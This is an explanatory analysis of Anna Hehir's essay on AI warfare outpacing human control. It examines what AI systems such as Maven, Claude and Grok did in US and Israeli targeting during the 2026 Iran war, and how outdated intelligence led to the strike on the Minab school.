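# Anna Hehir's argument that AI warfare is outpacing human control, and the Iran war evidence for and against it

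## What does Hehir's essay say, and what was it answering?

Anna Hehir's *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* is an opinion essay that the nonprofit outlet Tech Policy Press published on April 3, 2026. By then the United States and Israel had been at war with Iran for five weeks, and American officials had confirmed that AI tools were helping with the airstrikes. Hehir argues that governments have begun using AI to help choose targets without understanding how accurate it is or the consequences of using it. She says the resulting strikes are too fast and too numerous for humans to check, and she calls for legally binding rules.

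Hehir is a professional advocate. She is Head of Military AI Governance at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The institute's profile *Anna Hehir* lists six years with Australia's foreign ministry, as a policy officer at the embassy in France, and time at the UN's disarmament office in Geneva.

The institute had been campaigning on autonomous weapons for years before the war. In 2018 it organized a pledge never to let a machine decide to take a human life. At the launch, the Future of Life Institute (2018) counted more than 160 companies and organizations and 2,400 individuals as signers, including Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) page now shows 5,218 signatures. In *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons*, Taylor Jones (2020) called a treaty banning such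 weapons the ideal outcome but conceded that the leading military powers might never sign one. Hehir argued for a treaty in Axios' podcast episode *Anna Hehir* (2024), though by then the aim was to ban "some of the most dangerous" autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's campaign page likewise asks for a ban on those that target humans.

In the 2020 position, Jones listed "supporting and enhancing human decision making" among the acceptable and beneficial military uses of AI, and thought it might even reduce civilian deaths. Hehir directs much of her criticism in the 2026 essay at that same use. The two views can be reconciled, because Jones accepted such tools only on the condition that people keep control of them, and Hehir argues that people are losing it. Her case therefore depends on showing that this condition is no longer being met.

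### The war, before and after the essay

The war began on February 28, 2026. According to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026*, the US and Israel said they were striking Iran's military infrastructure, its nuclear and missile programme and its security forces. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired back at Israel and at US bases across the region, and sea traffic through the Strait of Hormuz largely stopped. The US calls the campaign Operation Epic Fury.

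Hehir published four days before the bombing paused. According to Chatham House's *US–Iran ceasefire* (2026), the three governments announced a two-week ceasefire on April 7. It took effect the next day, and President Trump extended it indefinitely on April 21. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, who was mediating, announced a permanent end to military operations on June 14, and by June 18 he had said that the leaders of the US and Iran had signed the agreement, as reported in TheJournal.ie's *US-Iran deal to take ‘immediate effect’ after both sides sign agreement* (2026). By mid-June the war had killed thousands of civilians and damaged almost 149,000 civilian structures, according to Nick Turse's *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran* (2026).

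The peace lasted about two weeks. The US then blamed Iran for drone attacks on two vessels in the strait and retaliated. The negotiators still met in Doha on June 30 and July 1, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. The ceasefire collapsed on July 8. American strikes and Iranian counterattacks continued until late July, when both sides stopped amid reports of dwindling munitions, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says halts Middle East attacks as US holds fire* (2026). They began trading attacks again in early September.

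Since then the war has mostly been fought over shipping, with a US naval blockade, Iranian attacks on tankers and small American strikes around the strait in November. There was still no settlement on December 4, when *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, from CBS News, reported that Tehran was calling its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. The bombing Hehir describes therefore belongs to the war's first phase, and she wrote without knowing how the rest would go.

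### What people knew, and feared, in March

A month before the essay, Tech Policy Press asked a group of specialists what they were watching in the war. Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett (2026) collected the answers in *Key Questions on the Role of Technology*, which contains much of the debate that Hehir joined. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether procedures for verifying targets were "holding up sufficiently" at the war's pace. Emile Ayoub and Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complained that a quarrel between the Pentagon and one company, Anthropic, was drawing attention away from Congress's failure to regulate. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hehir also discusses the quarrel, describing the government's response as "attempted retaliation" and as a sign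 that officials are worrying about the wrong things.

Officials had said little about how the US military was using AI in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, had confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and said that work that once took hours or days now took seconds. He also said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), which quoted him a week before Hehir's essay appeared, said it was unclear how, and how extensively, the military was using these tools in Iran. Senate Democrats had written to the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, to ask whether AI had helped select a girls' school in the southern town of Minab as a target, but they had received no public answer when Hehir wrote.

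### Two kinds of system

"Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence of noticing a possible target, identifying it, fixing its position, deciding whether to attack and with what, carrying out the attack, and assessing the damage. AI can be used at any of these steps, and most of the argument depends on which steps it is used for.

An AI decision-support system sorts data and suggests targets, priorities or weapons to people who then decide whether to strike. For example, the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built and US forces used in Iran, can present an officer with a list of proposed targets, each with coordinates and a rank. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A soldier might launch a small drone over a district to search for a rocket launcher using a stored image. The drone circles,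 finds something that matches the image, and dives at it without anyone approving that particular attack.

Jones defined autonomous weapons slightly differently, as those that identify, select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". That standard is disputed, since it is unclear whether an officer who has four seconds to approve each entry on a list has meaningful control. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the distinction between the two kinds of system is superficial in practice. She told Hendrix and colleagues that the difference is often one person, who is likely to suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) also groups drones with targeting-support platforms, as systems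 whose deployment has outpaced regulation.

Hehir never says whether she agrees with Khlaaf, but she writes as if she does. In one sentence, she imagines an autonomous drone swarm acting on a partly fabricated intelligence assessment that someone approved in seconds. Her evidence from Iran concerns decision support, but she ends by asking for rules for "meaningful human control over autonomous weapons". Whether readers see a gap between the evidence and the rules depends on whether they think the officer's check is real or nominal.

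### The argument in six steps

Hehir does not number her points, and she circles back to several of them. Put in order, they run as follows.

1. Governments are deploying AI that they poorly understand. The deployment is reported fact. Hehir states the poor understanding as fact too, but she is inferring it, and the most specific thing she offers is one episode: when pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024 that killed civilians, the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name) replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part. That is good evidence of bad record-keeping. It is weaker evidence that the military did not know how accurate its tools were.

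2. The tools raise the speed and number of strikes. Here she relies on reported fact, namely the American and Israeli claim of 4,000 targets hit in four days, which she says exceeds the first six months of the bombing campaign against ISIS. The causal part, that AI made the difference, is an inference that others shared. Feldstein had already written that "none of this would have been possible" without it.

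3. People cannot check targets at that pace. She gives several reasons, and they are of different kinds. There is too little time and too much data; people trust the software more than they should, and their own skills wither from disuse; and some militaries use game-like interfaces that reward units for hits. For Gaza she presents this as reported fact, with operators spending "mere seconds" on each approval. For targeting more generally she is more careful than her title. The growing number of targets, she writes, "raises the question" of whether people can still verify them fully. As applied to Iran, then, this step is a prediction.

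4. Errors multiply, and so does lawful harm. This is prediction as well, and much of it is in the conditional. False data "can cascade" unnoticed through connected systems until someone makes a catastrophic decision. Separately, a force that can strike far more often can kill far more civilians even if it breaks no rule.

5. Existing law does not catch this. International humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies its proportionality rule to each attack: the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. Hehir notes that a strike which kills ten civilians can pass. A thousand such strikes in a day would kill ten thousand people, and every one of them might pass. That the assessment goes strike by strike is her report of the law. That the total ought to count is a moral judgment, and she puts the crucial point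 as a question, asking whether the law has "fallen behind".

6. So states need legally binding rules, national and international, that keep a responsible human behind every targeting decision. This is a moral judgment, resting on her view that nobody should delegate decisions about life and death to algorithms "without robust oversight". It also assumes, as a prediction, that rules would work and that the time for making them is running out.

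The fourth step's claim about errors depends on the third step, because if officers could catch bad targets at speed, faster targeting would not have to mean more mistakes. Its claim about lawful harm does not, because the thousand lawful strikes would still be a problem even if the software and the checking were perfect. Critics who reply that AI targeting is accurate, or soon will be, are therefore answering only part of her case. Hehir also anticipates this reply, writing that a weapon good enough to tell friend from foe would also be good enough to hunt down chosen individuals or groups.

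That last worry is part of a second argument, made alongside the six steps, that autonomous weapons themselves might escalate a crisis by accident or spread to terrorists and repressive regimes. This is the institute's older argument. It is close to what Jones wrote in 2020 and depends little on the war in Iran.

### What she does not claim

Hehir uses the strike on the school in Minab to illustrate the danger of acting quickly on faulty intelligence, which exists with or without software. She writes that nearly 200 children and teachers died; Iran put the dead at 168 or more, most of them schoolchildren. She says the strike "has been blamed primarily on human error" and does not claim that AI chose the school. Readers may still infer more than her words support, because in the same paragraph she charges that governments do not understand their AI, and in the next she mentions the confirmed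 use of AI in Iran alongside the deaths of unarmed civilians, without stating that one caused the other.

Hehir also does not claim that machines in Iran attacked people without human approval. She comes close when she calls minimal human involvement in the kill chain "a feature, not a bug", but she is describing how such systems are designed, and she does not address Admiral Cooper's assurance about final decisions. She does not compare civilian deaths per strike with and without AI. That comparison would make her complaint about accuracy much stronger, though her complaint about scale does not need it.

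Hehir accuses "governments" in general of poor understanding, but the American government is the only one whose statements on AI targeting she examines. She names Israel in her opening sentence, and the count of 4,000 targets covers both countries' forces, yet she says almost nothing about how Israeli forces used AI against Iran. Her evidence on Israeli AI targeting comes from the separate campaign in Gaza. She wants conditions on the use of AI for decision support and does not ask militaries to give AI up. The only outright ban she mentions, which the International Committee of the Red Cross and a coalition of civil society groups support, would cover autonomous weapons that target people.

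## What did AI do in choosing targets in Iran?

Hehir asks what role "algorithmic targeting" plays, and says governments should have answered that long before using it in combat. The answer is still incomplete. American forces used AI to sort intelligence, pick out possible targets, rank them and match them with weapons, and their commander says people made every final decision. But for the first day's strikes, the US military worked from a list it had kept for years. Neither the US nor Israel has disclosed how many of the later targets were first identified by software.

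### One target, from sensor to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, puts intelligence from many sources on one map and lets staff plan a strike without leaving the program. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, so most of what is publicly known about the targeting steps comes from demonstrations, exercises and Palantir's documents.

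Suppose the target is a missile launcher beside a warehouse. A satellite photographs it, a drone films it, and a listening station picks up radio traffic nearby. Maven gathers all of this in one place. Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, was already feeding 179 data sources into its version of Maven in 2024. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, recalled that before such tools people spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together.

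Computer-vision software, which learns to recognize kinds of object from example images, then draws a yellow box around the launcher on an analyst's screen. The analyst should confirm the label. At this point the software has only detected an apparent launcher, and someone still has to establish that it really is one and that attacking it would be lawful.

If the launcher passes, it joins the other targets in the system. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises. In these exercises, staff narrowed the possible targets to the lawful ones, ranked them by priority and assigned them to the units that would fire.

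Maven also ranks the aircraft and other forces that could attack the launcher, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Maven recommends specific weapons, taking into account how many are left and how they performed in earlier attacks on the same kind of target. According to the same report, the software also assesses whether a strike would have a legal basis. AI tools can also estimate collateral damage or help people do so, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. If Central Command used these functions in Iran, the officer approving a strike would have relied on software for part of the legal assessment as well as for identifying the target.

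The request then goes up the chain of command inside the same program, and an officer approves or rejects it. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user can order the strike from the same interface that displayed the detection. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take "eight or nine systems". After the missile lands, drones and satellites show the damage and analysts record it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that the system can review those damage reports and produce new target lists in minutes. A launcher that survived could therefore be back on the list almost at once.

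In the exercises that Probasco studied, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. A headquarters could use the saved labor to examine each target more carefully or to hit more targets. Hehir's argument depends on militaries mostly choosing to hit more targets.

### What the language models added

Computer vision finds objects in pictures. Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, read and write text, and Maven's users can ask them questions in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the models could also search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time and suggest courses of action. An anonymous official at the same agency said the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain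 from computer vision. Both spoke to the journalist Katrina Manson, and CSIS cites her book on Maven.

Much of what AI did in Iran was clerical. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told a congressional committee in May that his troops had used AI "bots" to produce lower-classification versions of top secret intelligence within seconds, according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). Those versions were easier to share with drone operators. At one point the military's daily use of Maven reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. That figure measures how much text the models processed, not how many targets they found.

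Accounts of Claude's part in finding targets seem to contradict each other. Central Command used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026). The Washington Post went further, citing people familiar with the system to report that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance (partially reprinted in The News International, *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, 2026).

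Officials described a more limited role for AI. In an article that Jewish World Review carried, Hawkins, a spokesman for Central Command, said that the tools do not "make targeting decisions". The New York Times (2026), relying largely on officials' accounts, reported on March 11 that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The next day, a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up lists of targets.

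Some of this disagreement is probably about what counts as a target. A military officer may use the word only for something people have vetted and put on a list, and consider a place flagged by software only a lead. Claude could then have pointed to hundreds of places that later became targets without "creating" any of them. The Post also credited the suggestions to the combined system, so Palantir's own software may have done much of the finding and ranking. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, described Claude's job as the smaller one of scanning and summarizing documents, and wrote that Maven itself can suggest targets.

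That doesn't fully resolve the conflict between the accounts. Hundreds of suggested targets in order of importance are a list in the ordinary sense. The person close to Anthropic also had an obvious reason to play down Claude's role, because the Times had reported a day earlier that the US was responsible for the strike on the school in Minab. It seems fairly safe to conclude that Claude helped officers find and sort candidates. It is unknown whether any of its suggestions led to a strike without substantial changes.

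### Grok and the court filing

The government made its most direct statement about a language model in a lawsuit over air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued Elon Musk's company xAI over the gas turbines at one of its data centers. On June 15 the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case on national security grounds and submitted a sworn declaration from Stanley.

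*Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) quotes Stanley as writing that the Pentagon "currently relies on" the Grok Gov Model, a military version of xAI's Grok, and that Maven uses it for missions "including targeting". The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* reports that the Grok model was one of only four AI models supporting critical operations on the military's secret and top secret networks. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) quotes a longer list of uses, including military planning, writing reports, predicting supply needs and managing personnel.

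The filing's claim that American forces had been able to hit 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours drew most of the attention. News reports disagree about which system Stanley credited. Fields wrote that it was Grok, and so did the report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Justice Department seeks dismissal of Clean Air Act suit against xAI*, which attributed the claim to the Justice Department. The AFP story in Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports that Maven "enabled" the strikes. Fields's longer quotation ends by praising the efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model", so Stanley evidently wanted to give Grok some of the credit.

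Grok probably played little part in choosing targets at the opening of the war. The figure matches the American count for the first four days, when by most accounts the language model inside Maven was Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI and could not easily start using other models. The government was also trying to persuade a judge that the country needed xAI's data center, so it had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable. Stanley's declaration is good evidence that Grok was in Maven by June and that the military used it to support targeting, but much weaker evidence about who or what chose targets in the first days of March.

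### Which targets did software propose?

Admiral Cooper gave his assurance about final decisions in a video that Central Command posted on X on March 11. He named no systems in it, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. He repeated the assurance at a Pentagon briefing on April 16, saying that humans were "always in the loop", as The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reported. Cooper was talking about the last decision before a strike, so his statement doesn't establish whether software or people proposed the target, supplied the coordinates and recommended the weapon.

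After the first phase of the bombing, Stanley did name the system, saying that Operation Epic Fury had "leveraged" Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. He didn't say that AI had picked all of those targets, and there is good evidence that it picked far fewer.

On the first day, American forces worked from Central Command's long-standing target list, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Albergotti, whose sources included former military officials, wrote that thousands of people build such a list over decades by gathering intelligence and studying satellite photographs, and that military lawyers scrutinize the results. Planners choose and review these "deliberate targets" before an operation begins. Albergotti wrote that AI was mostly for identifying unknown or moving targets.

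Planners might use Maven only to assign an aircraft to a headquarters bunker that had been on the target list since 2010, whereas a launcher that left its tunnel the night before might be in the system only because software spotted it. Both strikes would count as AI-assisted. Klare reported a White House breakdown of the 13,000 targets that includes 1,450 in Iran's industrial base. Because factories do not move, analysts could have listed many of them long before the war.

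Some evidence supports the other side. Feldstein, the Carnegie scholar who had earlier asked whether verification was keeping up, told O'Connor in November that militaries are using these systems mainly to generate "as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible" (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). If he is right, the software's share of new targets probably grew as American forces worked through the old list. But no published figure gives that share. The most specific number is still the Post's "hundreds", which describes the planning before the war.

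Hehir's phrase "AI-generated targeting" is stronger than the evidence supports for the American campaign in Iran. "AI-assisted" would be accurate, and much of her argument about scale would still hold. A force with a thousand targets has to assign weapons and aircraft to all of them, and Maven speeds up that work whether people or AI made the list.

### Are her numbers right?

Hehir's figure of 4,000 targets in four days is the total claimed by the US and Israeli militaries. It came from Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm from airstrikes, according to WDEF's *US-Israel conducted more strikes per day in Iran*. The US accounted for about half of the total. By March 5, Central Command had reported more than 2,000 targets, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

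The Israeli half of the joint figure is less certain. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies counted only about 600 Israeli strikes in the first five days, according to Ynet's *Why Israel is now striking more targets in Iran than US*, which also reported that Israel's attacks rose sharply afterwards. For the whole 38 days, the Israeli military reported about 4,000 targets and 10,800 attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post, and a single target could be an entire base. If Israel had hit 2,000 targets in the first four days, that would be half its total for the campaign. It seems more likely that the joint figure mixes targets with individual strikes. Hehir was careful to write that the two countries "claimed" to have hit 4,000.

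Her comparison with the war against ISIS is correct. Six months into that campaign, the US said it had hit just over 3,000 targets. But that air war was much slower than several others she could have chosen. When Israel escalated its campaign in Lebanon in 2024, it announced 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours, well above the American figure for the first day in Iran. Cooper said the Iran operation was nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003.

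Cooper's comparison is hard to reconcile with the claim in CSIS's guide to Maven that striking 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what had been possible before the system existed. If the US managed about half as much in 2003, without Maven, the software cannot have multiplied the number of strikes by ten. Cooper may have been measuring something other than targets, but the comparison with 2003 still suggests that AI increased the size of an opening assault much less than the comparison with ISIS implies.

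Hehir's least reliable figure is the reported US aim "to achieve 1000 strikes in one hour". It probably comes from Probasco's 2024 study, which said Army leaders wanted units using Maven to make a thousand good decisions in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". Some of those decisions would be not to fire. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* gives another version, in which Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour for people to consider. Neither figure refers to strikes. A thousand strikes an hour would be about 24 times the average rate on the first day in Iran, and would require many more aircraft and missiles as well as faster software.

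The correction does not help the Pentagon much, because a goal of a thousand judgments an hour bears more directly on Hehir's worry about human checking than a goal of a thousand strikes would.

The pace also fell after the first day. American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by March 11 and more than 13,000 by April 6, an average of about 340 a day over the 38 days. CSIS found that the rate had settled at between 300 and 500 a day after three weeks. The average for the last two weeks was 273, according to The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026). The first day, for which planners had been preparing longest, was the busiest. If fast software were the main reason for the number of strikes, one might expect the rate to have fallen less. Surprise, weapons stocks and a shrinking supply of worthwhile targets would also have affected the rate, and nobody can separate their effects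 from AI's using the available figures.

### Israel

Less is known about the Israeli half of the campaign, which Israel calls Operation Roaring Lion. The Israeli military has confirmed that it used AI, and described that use in broader terms than Cooper did. A senior official told the news site Ynet that the use was unprecedented and that AI was helping the air force plan and coordinate strikes in Iran and Lebanon. The military also had AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks with some independence, working in classified systems to detect missile launchers. An official quoted in Calcalist's *From drones to warnings* said the military also used AI to plan missions, detect drones and give Israeli civilians more accurate warnings. The military had set up an AI division the previous December.

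These statements show that AI helped direct aircraft, but they contain little about how the targets were chosen. Beshi, whose unit the Israeli military has praised for its part in the war, told All Israel News that AI-processed data could change an aircraft's path "so as to focus on certain targets more than others". Beshi would not explain how the system worked.

The claims about target selection come from news reports that rely on unnamed sources. A general with direct knowledge of both countries' operations told The Economist that Israel had given its decision-support systems more autonomy to generate targets "than I would ever have been given", according to Hvylya's *Israel gives AI more autonomy in target generation*. Israeli officers came to the joint preparations with a "target bank" of thousands of Iranian sites, each already matched with a weapon. People did at least part of the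 work of building this bank. Ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* describes an intelligence branch whose teams built it, and which took on more staff as the number of possible targets rose by hundreds of percent after the 12-day war of June 2025.

Reports about the killing of Khamenei also describe a mixture of AI and human work. According to Ynet's *The first AI war?*, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that AI had helped Israel analyze the communications of Iran's leaders, which led to the strikes that killed them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traced the same strikes to years of work by the Mossad, which recruits human sources, and by the cyber specialists of Unit 8200. It also reported that late intelligence about a change in a meeting's time determined when the attack began. AI may well have helped sort the intercepted calls, but neither account shows that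 it selected Khamenei as a target, and Israel would hardly have needed AI to identify Iran's supreme leader as one.

Journalists linked two systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to Israel's target lists in Gaza. Arab Reform Initiative's *AI and the US-Israel-Iran War*, which reviewed the evidence in the spring, found no documented proof that Israel had used either in Iran. It said the speed and number of attacks suggested that Israel had used something similar, but a large target bank that people had spent months preparing could also explain a fast start. Israel has not disclosed how many of its Iranian targets AI generated, or what its officers had to check before approving one.

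## Did AI cause the strike on the Minab school?

The target list that American forces used on the first day of the war included a school. Analysts had listed the building as military when it belonged to a naval base, and nobody updated the entry after it became a school about a decade ago. AI almost certainly did not make that mistake. But it may have contributed to the failure to catch the mistake, because officers were approving targets quickly in the last days before the war and some reportedly expected the Maven software to warn them about old intelligence. The Pentagon has investigated but had not published its findings by early December 2026.

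### The morning of February 28

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard navy base in Minab, about 16 miles from the Strait of Hormuz. Girls and boys studied there on separate floors, though early reports called it a girls' school. It was one of more than 30 schools of that name for families tied to the Guard or other state institutions, although other local children attended too, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*.

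February 28 was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and staff at the school in Minab started phoning parents to collect their children. Many parents had not arrived when the first missile hit. The provincial governor said this was at about 10:45. In one of many accounts collected by Airwars (2026), a teacher who was in the schoolyard put it at about 11:16, which fits better with the first social media posts, shortly after 11:30. She said a second missile followed in less than a minute. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved some of the children to the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit there. Iran's education ministry counted three hits on the school, but the number is still uncertain.

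The missiles seem to have hit their intended targets, so a stray missile is an unlikely cause. Amnesty International (2026) found that the school and 12 other structures in the adjacent Guard compound took direct hits. Wes Bryant, a former Air Force targeting specialist who had advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, reviewed satellite images for an early analysis that TribLive carried. He called the strikes "picture perfect" and thought the most likely explanation was "target misidentification", meaning that the forces attacked the building without realizing it might be full of civilians.

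A video showed a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base next to the school, and the US is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran. By March 11, a preliminary military investigation had found the US responsible, The New York Times reported. The US has still not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Cooper denied that American munitions had hit 38 other damaged schools and health facilities in Iran, but his denial did not cover Minab (Airwars, 2026).

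### How many people died?

The best count is now at least 157 people, 123 of them children, against Hehir's "nearly 200".

The higher figures may have come from a misreading. Within days, Iranian authorities put the total at 168 dead. On March 3 the judiciary's news agency said these included at least 110 schoolchildren, 26 teachers and four parents, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), though the agency's own breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. Later that month CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cited state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers. Someone seems to have mistaken the total for the number of children and then added the teachers, which makes 182. That rounds naturally to "nearly 200", a phrase CNN (2026) still used in July.

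On April 9, six days after Hehir's essay appeared, the prosecutor in Minab lowered the official death toll to 156: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. The early totals may have been too high because investigators needed DNA tests to identify many of the victims.

Airwars checked the prosecutor's list by looking for independent evidence of each death and reconstructing family trees to link siblings and parents. By July it had named 157 victims and put the upper limit at 168. None of the children was older than 13. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already matched some of the reported names to details on body bags and caskets. Iranian state media have continued to use the older number, which Press TV's *Protest performance ‘Remember Minab’ held in Tehran* (2026) repeated in November.

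| Date in 2026 | Who gave the count | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Iran's education ministry, in Airwars | 149 (students only) | 149 |
| March 3 | Iranian authorities, in Amnesty International | 168 | 110 or 120 |
| March 11 | Iranian officials, in The New York Times | at least 175 | most |
| March | Iranian state media, in CNN | at least 182 | 168 |
| April 3 | Hehir | nearly 200 | not given |
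| April 9 | Minab's prosecutor, in Airwars | 156 | 120, plus a fetus |
| July | Named victims, in Airwars | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |
| November | Press TV | 168 | most |

Hehir's figure was too high, probably by 25 to 40 deaths. It was close to what major news outlets were reporting when she wrote, and her argument doesn't depend on the difference.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The building had once been part of the base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times show that Iran fenced it off between 2013 and 2016. Workers removed the watchtowers nearby, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and colored the walls blue and pink. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong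 online presence* showed that the school also had a website and had been active online for years.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of places that American forces might attack. Each place has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. The central system, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering information by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Much of this comes from a Los Angeles Times report summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

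In 2019 an analyst noticed that the building in Minab had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the people who developed targets never saw the note. Analysts reviewed the building several times but did not correct its entry. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target.

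Old imagery does not fully explain this. The imagery was seven years old, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites. That would date it to about 2019, when the play area had already been visible for roughly two years. If that date is right, a careful look at the image should have raised doubts. Perhaps the reviewers trusted the label, or perhaps there were too few of them to look carefully at everything. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early days, described targeting as a dying career field that the military had neglected during two decades of counterterrorism. He said that even in 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

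The military still had chances to catch the mistake shortly before the war. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders were warned that the intelligence behind the targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Two of the sources said that the commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", because they were rushing to supply targets for the start of the war.

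Target vetting, a check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current, might also have caught the error. American doctrine makes this step optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign.

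### The missing staff

The Pentagon had also dismissed most of its civilian harm mitigation staff, who work to prevent, investigate and learn from harm to civilians. It had adopted a plan for this work in 2022 and assigned around 200 people to it. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90 percent of the program disappeared under Hegseth. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. A US official told PBS, in a broadcast carried by WHYY, that the cut at the command was two-thirds. The two accounts would roughly agree if the official was counting the refilled posts.

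Former staff say they would have started work months before the war, mapping where civilians lived and gathered, and updating the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection center, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the center's work on the list, which everyone there already knew was out of date.

It is plausible that the people removed by the cuts would have found the school, since it was on public maps and had its own website, but no one can say how likely they were to notice the mistake. The building apparently stayed on the target list even while their program was running, from about 2023 to early 2025, and Bryant and his colleagues are judging the value of their own former jobs.

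### How the explanation changed

In March, the officials who spoke to reporters mostly cleared AI. The New York Times reported that investigators had looked into whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, and that officials thought an ordinary human error was much more likely. Albergotti went further on March 18, reporting that his sources blamed the people who build the target lists. Hehir's remark about human error therefore accurately summarized the reporting when she wrote.

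Some details were already in dispute. One person told The Washington Post that the building had been on the list as a factory. Another said there was an arms depot in the same area, but did not know whether the missile had missed it or officials had mistaken the school for it. The New York Times' sources said only that the DIA had coded the school as a military target.

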